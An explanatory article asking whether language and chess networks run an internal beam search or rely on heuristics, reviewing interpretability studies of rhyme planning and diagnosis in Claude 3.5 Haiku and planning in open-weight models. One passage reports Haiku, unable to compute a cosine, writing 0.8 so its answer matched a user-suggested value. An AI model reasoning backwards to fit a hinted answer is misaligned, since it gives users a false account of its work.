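# Beam search or domain-specific heuristics: how neural networks consider several possible continuations

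## What beam search and domain-specific heuristics would each look like inside a network

A neural network that writes text or plays a board game produces its output one step at a time, and at most steps more than one continuation would be acceptable. In several such networks, researchers have found internal representations of words or moves beyond the current step. Two accounts could explain these findings. The network may have learned something like beam search, a general procedure that extends several candidate continuations (words, moves or longer sequences it could still produce) in parallel, scores them and drops the weak ones. Or it may have learned domain-specific heuristics, rules that give good outputs in one kind of task without extending or comparing candidates.

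The two accounts lead to different predictions about other tasks. A general procedure for extending and comparing candidates could in principle work for chess, verse and computer code, while a rule about rhyming sounds would not help with chess.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 1, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*). The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. A separate program then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and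 runs the model again.

Each run from input to output is a forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token position holds a long list of numbers and a fixed stack of layers runs in sequence, each updating these lists. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information between positions, using weights that the network computes from the content, and the rest of the layer works on each position separately. Activations are the numbers that the network computes during a forward pass. Researchers call a direction or unit in the activations a feature when they can match it to a concept, such as a particular word. Transformers also work outside language, and one can play chess by treating each of the 64 squares as a token.

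### Beam search as an ordinary algorithm

Beam search looks for a sequence with high total probability. Its score for a partial sequence is a sum of log probabilities, one for each token given everything before it:

score(y₁, …, yₜ) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest score is also the most probable one. Cooper and colleagues, who credit the method to work by Lowerre in 1976, describe a round of the search with beam width k in three steps:

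1. For each of the k partial sequences in the beam, run the model to get the probability of every possible next token.
2. Extend each partial sequence by each token, and add the new log probability to the old score.
3. Keep the k extended sequences with the highest scores, whichever parents they came from, and drop the rest.

Beam search with a width of one is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and never revisits the choice. An exhaustive search over sequences of length T with a vocabulary of V tokens would have to score V^T sequences. Greedy decoding needs on the order of V × T operations, and beam search with width k needs k times as many, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

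An example with width 2 shows what the extra work buys. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are possible, with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and then the best of A's continuations. The beam holds on to both A and B, extends both, and compares the results:

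| Sequence | Probability | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| B, then its best continuation | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | −1.02 |
| A, then its best continuation | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | −1.56 |
| A, then its second continuation | 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.198 | −1.62 |
| A, then its third continuation | 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192 | −1.65 |

Greedy decoding ends with a score of 0.21 and beam search with 0.36. B scored lower than A until the search extended it, and the search kept B after the first round only because the beam width was two.

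A higher score does not always mean better text. Every additional token adds a negative number to the score, so shorter sequences tend to score higher. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, reports that wide beams made machine translations worse for this reason, and that exact search for the most probable translation often returned the empty sequence. Dividing the score by a power of the length partly helps. Many users now sample from the distribution instead.

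This kind of beam search runs outside the network. A program stores the partial sequences, runs the model on each one and prunes them, while the model supplies only next-token probabilities. Good results from this method are therefore not evidence of what happens within a forward pass. The open question is whether training can produce a similar search in the network's activations, without a programmer writing code to list and sort the candidates.

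### Where the hypothesis of internal search came from

The usual account of this possibility comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search through anything. Whether a network is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

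Their alternative to an optimizer was "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", and they gave reasons to expect each. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no need to produce a search there. In a varied environment they expected search to pay. Suppose that training can apply an amount P of optimization effort, spread over N situations that each require a different policy. Suppose too that the trained network applies an amount x of its own effort whenever it meets a situation, and that equipping it to do so costs f(x) of the training effort. Each situation then receives

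(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the share that comes from training shrinks, and x dominates. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model. They also guessed that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They had no example of such a network, and they noted that an optimizer would be hard to recognise because the term has no precise definition.

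### A heuristic that does the same job

Chess also has a good example of a heuristic. A knight forks two pieces when it moves to a square from which it attacks both. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, point out that a network could learn to play forks purely from how they look on the board. Such a rule might add 2 to the logit of any knight move whose target square is a knight's jump away from both the enemy king and the enemy queen. If the fork and a quiet move would otherwise have equal logits, the rule multiplies the odds between them by about 7.4, giving the fork 88% of their combined probability. The rule uses only the current position, without representing the opponent's reply or the capture of the queen that makes the fork worth playing.

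The rule fails when an enemy pawn guards the target square, because the opponent can take the knight. A search that looked one reply past the knight move would find the capture and lower the move's score. But training could also add a second rule that subtracts 3 from the logit when a pawn guards the square, and the network would then choose correctly in both positions without any search. With enough such corrections, a collection of rules can imitate a search across all the positions that occur in training. Studies of this question therefore look at activations as well as moves and words.

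Search and heuristics can also occur together. Beam search has to score its candidates, and the scorer may well be a heuristic. For example, a chess program could extend ten moves in parallel and rank the resulting positions using only the fork rule. A network can also have several candidates active at once without searching. After finishing a line with "night", it might activate "light", "sight" and "bright" together through a learned association between sounds and words.

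Look-ahead along a single line falls between the two accounts. The network uses a representation of a future step to choose the present one, but it has no rival line to compare it with. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test for. Improvisation is furthest from search, because the network picks each token without using any representation of a later target.

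### What a fixed number of layers allows

A network could extend all the sequences in a beam in parallel, because they do not depend on one another during that step. But the rounds must happen in order, since each one extends the sequences that survived the last. A direct copy of beam search that looks T steps ahead would need T successive rounds of extending, scoring and pruning within one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers.

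He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the constraint in *Ceiling of a Task* by treating the network as a circuit. Each layer reads only the results of the layer below, so information can travel at most L steps through L layers. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and reads it back as input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) had proved a formal version of this constraint in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that constant-depth circuits built from gates that can count their inputs can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They traced this limit to the same parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale.

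He and colleagues tested the consequences on a task designed to be sequential. The model receives a list of rearrangements of five objects, each chosen from 60 possible rearrangements, and must give the result of applying them all in order. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each item solved every length tested, up to 128 items. Models that had to answer at once did no better than guessing (one in 60) on long lists, though those with more layers handled longer lists before failing.

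A network can look ahead by more than one step per layer, because different positions can link neighbouring pairs of facts at the same time, and the next layer can link the pairs. For a symbolic task that requires chaining facts together, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the most steps that L layers can chain in one pass, given a wide enough network, between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. The maximum is therefore three or four steps for three layers, and at least 511 for ten. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that under common conjectures no transformer of fixed depth can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph for inputs of every length, but a depth of d suffices up to length 2^((d−20)/2), or 1,024 for a depth of 40. Both results concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and don't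 establish whether training finds such a setting.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations between one token and the next in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Such chains are long enough for a good deal of computation, but a single layer uses many of the operations. On theoretical grounds, the researchers expect a network of limited depth to struggle with a lot of planning in one pass.

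This suggests that internal beam search would hold several candidates side by side and follow them for a few steps. The layers of an ordinary transformer also have separate weights, so machinery that extends candidates in the fifth layer is not available in the ninth unless training has also produced it there. Hubinger and colleagues expected limits on computing time to push training towards heuristics worked out in advance.

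Other designs loosen the limit. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can use the same mechanism for every round of the search. Some experimental language models feed their final activations directly back in as input, which has a similar effect. Any language model can also spread a search over the tokens it writes, since it runs another forward pass for each one.

### Five tests

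The labels "beam search" and "heuristic" are too coarse for most of the evidence, because a network may have some parts of a search and lack others. The following tests check for each part separately. Each uses the earlier example with A and B, assuming that the comparison happens in the activations.

1. Separation: the network represents two or more candidates at once, in such a way that an experimenter can remove A and leave B in place.
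2. Binding: later steps belong to their own candidate. The continuation worth 0.9 goes with B, and disappears if B does, while the continuations of A stay.
3. Scoring: each extended candidate has a value on a common scale, and the choice follows the values. Something in the activations plays the part of 0.36 and 0.21, and reversing their order reverses the output. The values need not be probabilities.
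4. Pruning: weak candidates drop out of later activations because of their scores. If an experimenter raises the score of a candidate that was about to drop out, it stays.
5. Generality: the same components do this work in more than one domain.

A network that passes the tests of separation, binding, scoring and pruning is effectively running an internal beam search. If it passes them only on chess positions, its search is domain-specific, which the generality test is meant to detect.

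The ordinary next-token distribution establishes at most separation, since it covers thousands of tokens and puts their probabilities on one scale. Binding fails because the entries are single tokens with no later steps attached. Scoring requires values for extended candidates, and a next-token probability need not reflect how good the continuation is. In the example, A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, although B leads to the better sequence. The network doesn't drop any candidates either, because softmax leaves every token with some probability and a program outside the network makes the pick. The output format is the same for a sonnet and a spreadsheet formula, but this isn't evidence of generality, because different computations could produce output in the same format.

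Evidence that a network represents several continuations separately can be mistaken for evidence that it compares them. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models on path-finding problems with two correct routes and found information inside the models about the correct route they did not take. They call this branch awareness. It is equally consistent with a search that compared both routes and with a network that marked every correct route and then took one without comparing them.

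### Tools for looking inside

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of experiment. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations, such as the move a chess network will make two steps from now. High accuracy means the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. But some of that accuracy may come from the probe learning to compute the answer itself. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of their chess network with random weights. It reached 15% accuracy, compared with 92% on the real network.

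That control doesn't address a second weakness, which is that a network can carry information it never uses for its task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used mutual information instead of probes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compress blocks of activations into a limited set of codes and count how often the codes occur together. This removes the worry about overly powerful probes, but it still measures association, and they do not treat it as a direct measure of planning.

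Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on a given set of activations. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted version that differs in some detail. The researcher then repeats the clean run, but replaces the activations at one place with those from the same place in the corrupted run and lets the rest of the forward pass continue as normal. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations held information that affects the output and differs between the two inputs.

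The result does not show what the information was about, so the choice of corruption matters a great deal. A drastic change to a chess position would disturb nearly every part of the network. Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes that altered their network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, hoping that such changes would mostly not affect shallow rules.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation instead of replacing it. An experimenter can zero a component's output, or zero a single attention weight, which cuts one route between two positions and leaves the others open. Any damage can make a network perform worse, so a convincing experiment also ablates comparable parts that should not matter. Ablation is the natural way to test binding, because an experimenter can cut the connection between B and its continuation and check whether B loses its advantage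 while A keeps its own.

In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the network's activations or subtracts one. If strengthening the feature for a word makes a model end its line with that word and choose earlier words to fit, then the feature influences the plan. But strong steering can move the activations into a range they never reach in normal use, where the network's response may be poor evidence of how it usually works. Steering the network towards continuation B also does not show that it would otherwise have compared B with continuation A.

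Several of the studies report the effect of an intervention as a change in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the output in question. A drop of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, and a drop of 1.5 lowers it to 18%. The same drop of 1.88 lowers 90% to 58%, but 99% only to 94%, so a sizeable effect in log odds can leave the network's first choice unchanged. A moderate average effect can also come from a few inputs with very large effects.

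Scoring and pruning are the hardest of the five to test with these tools. A researcher would have to find the value the network attaches to each extended candidate, raise or lower one value without changing the candidate itself, and then follow the candidate through the later layers. If the output changes with the values, that supports scoring. To support pruning, the candidate itself must disappear when its value falls, but a candidate can also fade from the activations because the network has already selected another for unrelated reasons.

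## Candidate rhymes and diagnoses in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and also end on the right sound. A model that picks each word without regard to the ending may reach the last word and find that no rhyme fits the sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, handles this problem. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, the team set out to show that Haiku did not plan its rhymes but found that it did plan them.

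### How the researchers traced features

A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), describes the method. Single units in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, many of which match a recognisable concept. On average, 235 features are active at any one token. Replacing the original parts with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

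The substitution has an average reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also copy that model's attention weights and hold them fixed. Then, if feature s has activation a and its connection to feature t has weight w, the direct effect of s on t is a × w. The input to t is the sum of all such effects.

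In an attribution graph, the nodes are the active features and the links are these contributions. The researchers start from an output word, trace the links backwards, discard the weak ones and manually group features with similar meanings. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it by suppressing or injecting features in Haiku itself.

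### From the sound of one line to the end of the next

Haiku was prompted to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It chose the most probable token at each step and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected to see improvisation. Near the end of the line, features for the required sound and features for the topic would add up and lift "rabbit" above other words. But the graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token after the first line, a point at which Haiku had not yet written any of the second. It showed the following steps:

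1. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for particular words at the newline, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the position just before the final word, these word features activate others that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

Further features promoted words containing the "ab" sound of "grab", so the match went beyond the last syllable.

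The "rabbit" features also appear in the graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line. In that graph, they promote features that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to connect a man's hunger to a rabbit, so the ending appears to have influenced the words leading up to it.

Spreading planning across several forward passes eases the limit set by a fixed number of layers. The candidate endings appear in the forward pass at the newline, and later passes can retrieve them through attention as Haiku writes the line. Haiku can therefore plan to end on "rabbit" without working out the whole line at the newline.

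### Suppressing and replacing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit", and the words in the middle changed to suit the new ending. They also injected a feature for "green", which had been a planned ending in a different poem. Haiku then wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They sampled the line 500 times in each experiment to estimate how likely the various endings were.

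The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token position after another, and the final word changed only when they did this at the newline. If the injection worked simply by making Haiku more likely to say "green", it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line.

To test whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem about moonlight, the original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead up to the new word. One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the animal's meaning as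 well as the word itself.

The injections measure how often an imposed target can take over a line, not how often Haiku forms a target on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or that Haiku may not always plan.

A project description on Manifund, a site for funding research, contains the objection that Anthropic offered a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. This overlooks the 25 poems but is fair about the detailed tracing, most of which concerns the carrot couplet. *What's the plan?* (2026), a later study of rhyming and question answering in other models, calls the rhyme work a pioneering case study. The later study requires evidence of both forward planning, in which a representation of the target appears early, and backward planning, in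 which the target shapes the words leading up to it. The carrot couplet meets both requirements, since the word features are present at the newline and affect the word "like".

### Two diagnoses at once

The medical example in the same paper also involves several candidates, in this case possible diagnoses. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku has to name one other symptom to ask about.

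Claude 3.5 Haiku's two most probable answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for the condition were active. These preeclampsia features received their strongest input from the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, and activated features for further symptoms of preeclampsia. Features for biliary disease, which affects the gallbladder and bile ducts, were active at the same time.

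The researchers then inhibited the preeclampsia features. The features for its associated symptoms became inactive, and Haiku's most probable answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disease. The preeclampsia diagnosis had therefore helped determine Haiku's question.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that this was an easy case with textbook symptoms. Across their medical prompts, part of the computation often followed steps a clinician would recognise, but many heuristics seemed to contribute in parallel, some less medically sound than others. For example, when a prompt described a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for meningitis symptoms became active even though meningitis was not especially likely.

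Another of the researchers' prompts is more relevant to search. It describes a man with growing fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku proposes asking about chest pain. This is a good question because chest pain is more typical of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, than of heart failure. A doctor could choose it by comparing how likely the symptom is under each diagnosis. Features for both conditions were active in Haiku and promoted the answer, but the researchers could not tell whether Haiku made this comparison. Few of the listed symptoms contributed to the features for acute coronary syndrome, and those only weakly. Haiku might instead have learned to ask about chest pain whenever a patient may have heart trouble.

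### Comparing lines, or looking up a rhyme

Both cases suggest that the network represents its candidates separately. When the researchers removed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead, and when they removed preeclampsia, biliary disease became the leading diagnosis.

Evidence for binding is weaker. "Like" depends on "rabbit", and visual disturbances depend on preeclampsia, so the leading candidate has later steps attached. The experiments don't establish whether the runner-up also had its own steps attached before the intervention. Haiku may have worked out a line for "habit" only after the intervention suppressed "rabbit". Similarly, showing that decreased appetite depends on biliary disease would require inhibiting the biliary features and finding that the answer becomes less likely.

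It would also be hard for Haiku to store several whole lines the way it stores several words, with one feature for each. If each of the six words before the rhyme had only 100 possible values, there would be 100⁶, or a trillion, possible lines, compared with 30 million features in the transcoder. A network could build lines from combinations of features, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest it must do for more complex plans, but they do not say how this works. In the couplet, they identified alternative endings but no alternative lines.

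Beam search would also work in a different order, extending beginnings such as "His hunger was" and "He ate it with" without a fixed ending. Haiku seems to pick the ending first and then write towards it. That alone doesn't rule out a search, because a network could propose several endings, sketch a line for each and keep the ending with the best line. This would require a score for each line.

A simpler account is that the sound of "grab it" retrieves rhyming words, the topic adds support to some of them, and the word with the most support becomes the target. Suppose the sound gives "rabbit" and "habit" 2 units of support each, while the carrot adds 2 to "rabbit" and 0.5 to "habit". "Rabbit" then leads by 4 to 2.5. If these totals worked like logits, the odds in its favour would be about 4.5 to 1. Suppressing "rabbit" by 3 units would leave it at 1, and "habit" would win by the same margin.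 This reproduces the central result of the intervention, even though the network never extends either word into a line.

The medical case fits the same pattern. Pregnancy and high blood pressure add support to preeclampsia, the best-supported diagnosis activates its typical symptoms, and one of these becomes the answer. If an intervention removes preeclampsia, the answer is a symptom of the next diagnosis instead. In both cases the candidates' strengths affect the output, which is part of what the scoring test requires. But the test also requires the strengths to reflect the value of a candidate after it has been extended, and these could come entirely from associations with the prompt.

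The "green" injections are slight evidence against line-by-line scoring. If Haiku compared finished lines for rhyme, it should have rejected "green" after a first line ending in "light", but it generally wrote towards the injected word. However, a strong injection might have overridden the rhyme scores.

Whether the model prunes losing candidates remains untested. In the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found the planning features active only at the newline. Both "habit" and the winning candidate, "rabbit", are absent at later positions, so the absence of "habit" there can't be evidence that a low score removed it.

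It is also unclear whether Haiku uses the same mechanism to choose among candidates in different tasks. The rhyme and diagnosis cases both involve several candidates and a winner, but the researchers did not identify any component that does the selecting in both. Haiku also worked backwards from a target in a mathematical task. It had to calculate a cosine and multiply the result by 5, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku couldn't compute the cosine, and it wrote down 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The user had supplied this target, so Haiku had no need to choose among candidates.

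When a prompt asked Haiku to join the first letters of four words, the model seems not to have planned the resulting word in advance. Separate groups of features promoted the individual letters, and the researchers found no representation of the whole word until Haiku had written it. The same model can therefore plan a word several tokens ahead in a poem and spell out a word in another task without planning it.

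The interventions at the newline are strong evidence that Haiku looks ahead in the couplet. The lookup account explains the published results on the choice between endings with fewer assumptions than a search over lines would need. The diagnosis case also involves competing candidates, but it is weaker evidence of planning, because a diagnosis explains the symptoms in the prompt and does not have to represent any later part of Haiku's output.

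### What an attribution graph can miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, which the researchers call existence proofs and a biased sample. Even there, the graphs capture only a small part of the computation, so the 50% and 70% figures for poems don't generalize to all of Haiku's writing.

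The interventions also have limits. The researchers usually changed several related features together and often set them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, so the usual doubts about strong steering apply. In a separate experiment on antonyms, they needed six times a feature's usual strength to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe this kind of validation as very coarse. They typically tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The same changes had reasonably similar effects in the original and replacement models one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over many layers.

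Two of the method's blind spots make it harder to tell search from lookup. Because the method holds attention weights fixed, its graphs would miss a comparison that worked by directing attention to the better candidate. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If Haiku had considered a third rhyme and suppressed it completely, the graph would show neither that rhyme nor the process that removed it.

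The transcoder can also make a computation look shallower than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy model with known workings, where the transcoder replaced several successive steps with a sum of one-step effects that gave the same output. The pressure to keep few features active can encourage this. A short path in a graph from a sound to a word is therefore only moderate evidence that Haiku itself uses a simple lookup.

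It is also uncertain what the lookup consists of. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, later examined how models find a rhyme for "bent". Some features promoted words ending in "-ent", but others promoted endings such as "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The group could not yet say whether the models combine many rough rules about spelling and sound or the transcoder had split a single rule into pieces. They also point out that an attribution graph records how a model handled one prompt and does not directly reveal the general algorithm.

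A different kind of prompt could help to separate the two accounts by limiting the second line to a short list of words that can form a sentence ending in "habit" but none ending in "rabbit". At the newline, a lookup based on sound and topic would still favour "rabbit", while a network that sketched and scored lines would favour "habit". If "habit" came out ahead, researchers would still have to find the sketched lines in the activations and show that removing them restores "rabbit", because a more elaborate lookup could also have learned to use the list.

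## Rhymes, questions and code in open-weight language models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can download open-weight models and examine all their activations. Two studies used such models to find out how common planning is, and their results seem to conflict. In *What’s the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues found signs of planning in every model they tested, including some with only one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found that a two-billion-parameter model improvised its answer to the carrot couplet, whereas Haiku had planned ahead.

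### Steering a rhyme and an answer

Maar and colleagues worked with rhyme families, which are groups of words such as "king" and "ring" that share an ending sound. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten families. To steer from one family to another, they averaged a model's activations at the end of the lines in each family and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

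They then gave the model a new line ending in "-ing" and added the vector in one layer at one token, either the last word of the line or the newline after it, whichever worked better. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The experiments covered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Most came in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. Larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than base models. Steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as each model rhymed without steering, except in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B,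 which rhymed poorly anyway.

For question answering, the researchers paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". They computed the vectors from questions that suggested each noun and added them near the end of a new question. Steering towards "whale" made the models more likely to give that answer and to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. However, steering produced the target noun much less often than a question that directly suggested it.

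### Separating the rhyme from the words before it

A changed rhyme is not enough to show planning, because the vector might affect only the choice of the last word. Maar and colleagues therefore used a regeneration test:

1. The model writes a second line, with or without steering.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model fills in the missing word, and they count how often it belongs to the intended rhyme family.

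If a model completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light" without seeing the first line, the earlier words have made that rhyme more likely. All the models scored above chance on this test. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original rhyme, so steering had also affected the words before the rhyme.

An improvising model could also beat chance by extending its line until a rhyming word fit. Shared subject matter could help too, since a line about night may lead to one about darkness, which could naturally end in "light". The steered lines make the second explanation less likely, because the rhyme changes while the subject of the first line stays the same.

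Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. This steering changed the rhyme in the larger models, and about 40% of lines matched the new sound exactly. They then removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme in either case, so steering had not made the earlier words lead into it any better. But the steering during completion may have been strong enough to hide a small improvement.

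Attribution graphs suggested how these models could rhyme without planning the line. The larger models usually showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching line break directed attention back to the first line, which supplied the rhyming sound. Some graphs also contained features for a particular upcoming word, often just before a short phrase such as "in the night".

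Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs "an" if it will write "accountant" next. The 14B model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed, even in the 4B and 8B models.

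Maar and colleagues checked a similar effect in Gemma 3 27B with a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, without steering, the model never answered "1", so steering had changed the number as well as the verb. The average effect was much weaker, and steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases.

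### The last word and the newline

In Haiku, the candidate rhymes appeared at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined the same difference with activation patching. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position with those from a line ending in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the percentage of completions that rhymed with the new word when they replaced the activations in every layer. Each percentage is based on 100 completions from five pairs of prompts.

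| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
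| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Replacing its activations in every layer has nearly the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that attends to the word only when it produces the rhyme would also score highly. A similar objection applies to steering at the last word in *What's the plan?*

The newline figures are more informative because the original word remains available to the model. Only Gemma 3 27B relied heavily on the newline in this test. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama 3 70B is larger and didn't. Ma and Rui also used probes to detect information about the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but replacing that information had almost no effect.

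### A causal test for planning and improvisation

Nainani and colleagues started from individual features instead of average activations. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features in a similar way to Anthropic's transcoder. Their definition of planning applies to a feature that is active before the model writes its next token, and to a target token that appears later in the output. The feature must meet two criteria:

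- Future-token encoding: when the researchers convert the feature's direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, the target is among the highest.
- Precursor influence: subtracting the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the target, and removes the target from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes the target but affects the output only just before the model writes that token counts as improvisation. A feature that encodes no future token is labeled "neither". Cases where the target already appears in the prompt or where steering produces nonsense are labeled "can't say".

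Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 16,384 such features in each, so testing every feature at every position would take too long. The researchers narrowed the search as follows:

1. Find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token. A set usually contained 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position.
2. Keep the features that encode a later token in the output, and group those with the same layer, position and target.
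3. Subtract each group at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. Work backwards through the successful groups to find the earliest point at which the target can still be removed.
5. Test the remaining features just before the target to identify improvisation.

### One poem and sixty programming problems

Given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step. There, features for sounds such as "et" combined with others related to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues' working hypothesis is that the model improvised in this poem.

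For code, they used the Mostly Basic Programming Problems benchmark (MBPP), a set of short Python tasks with automatic tests. They took the first 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved. The pipeline labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36. The model also switched between the two modes within a task, sometimes from one token to the next.

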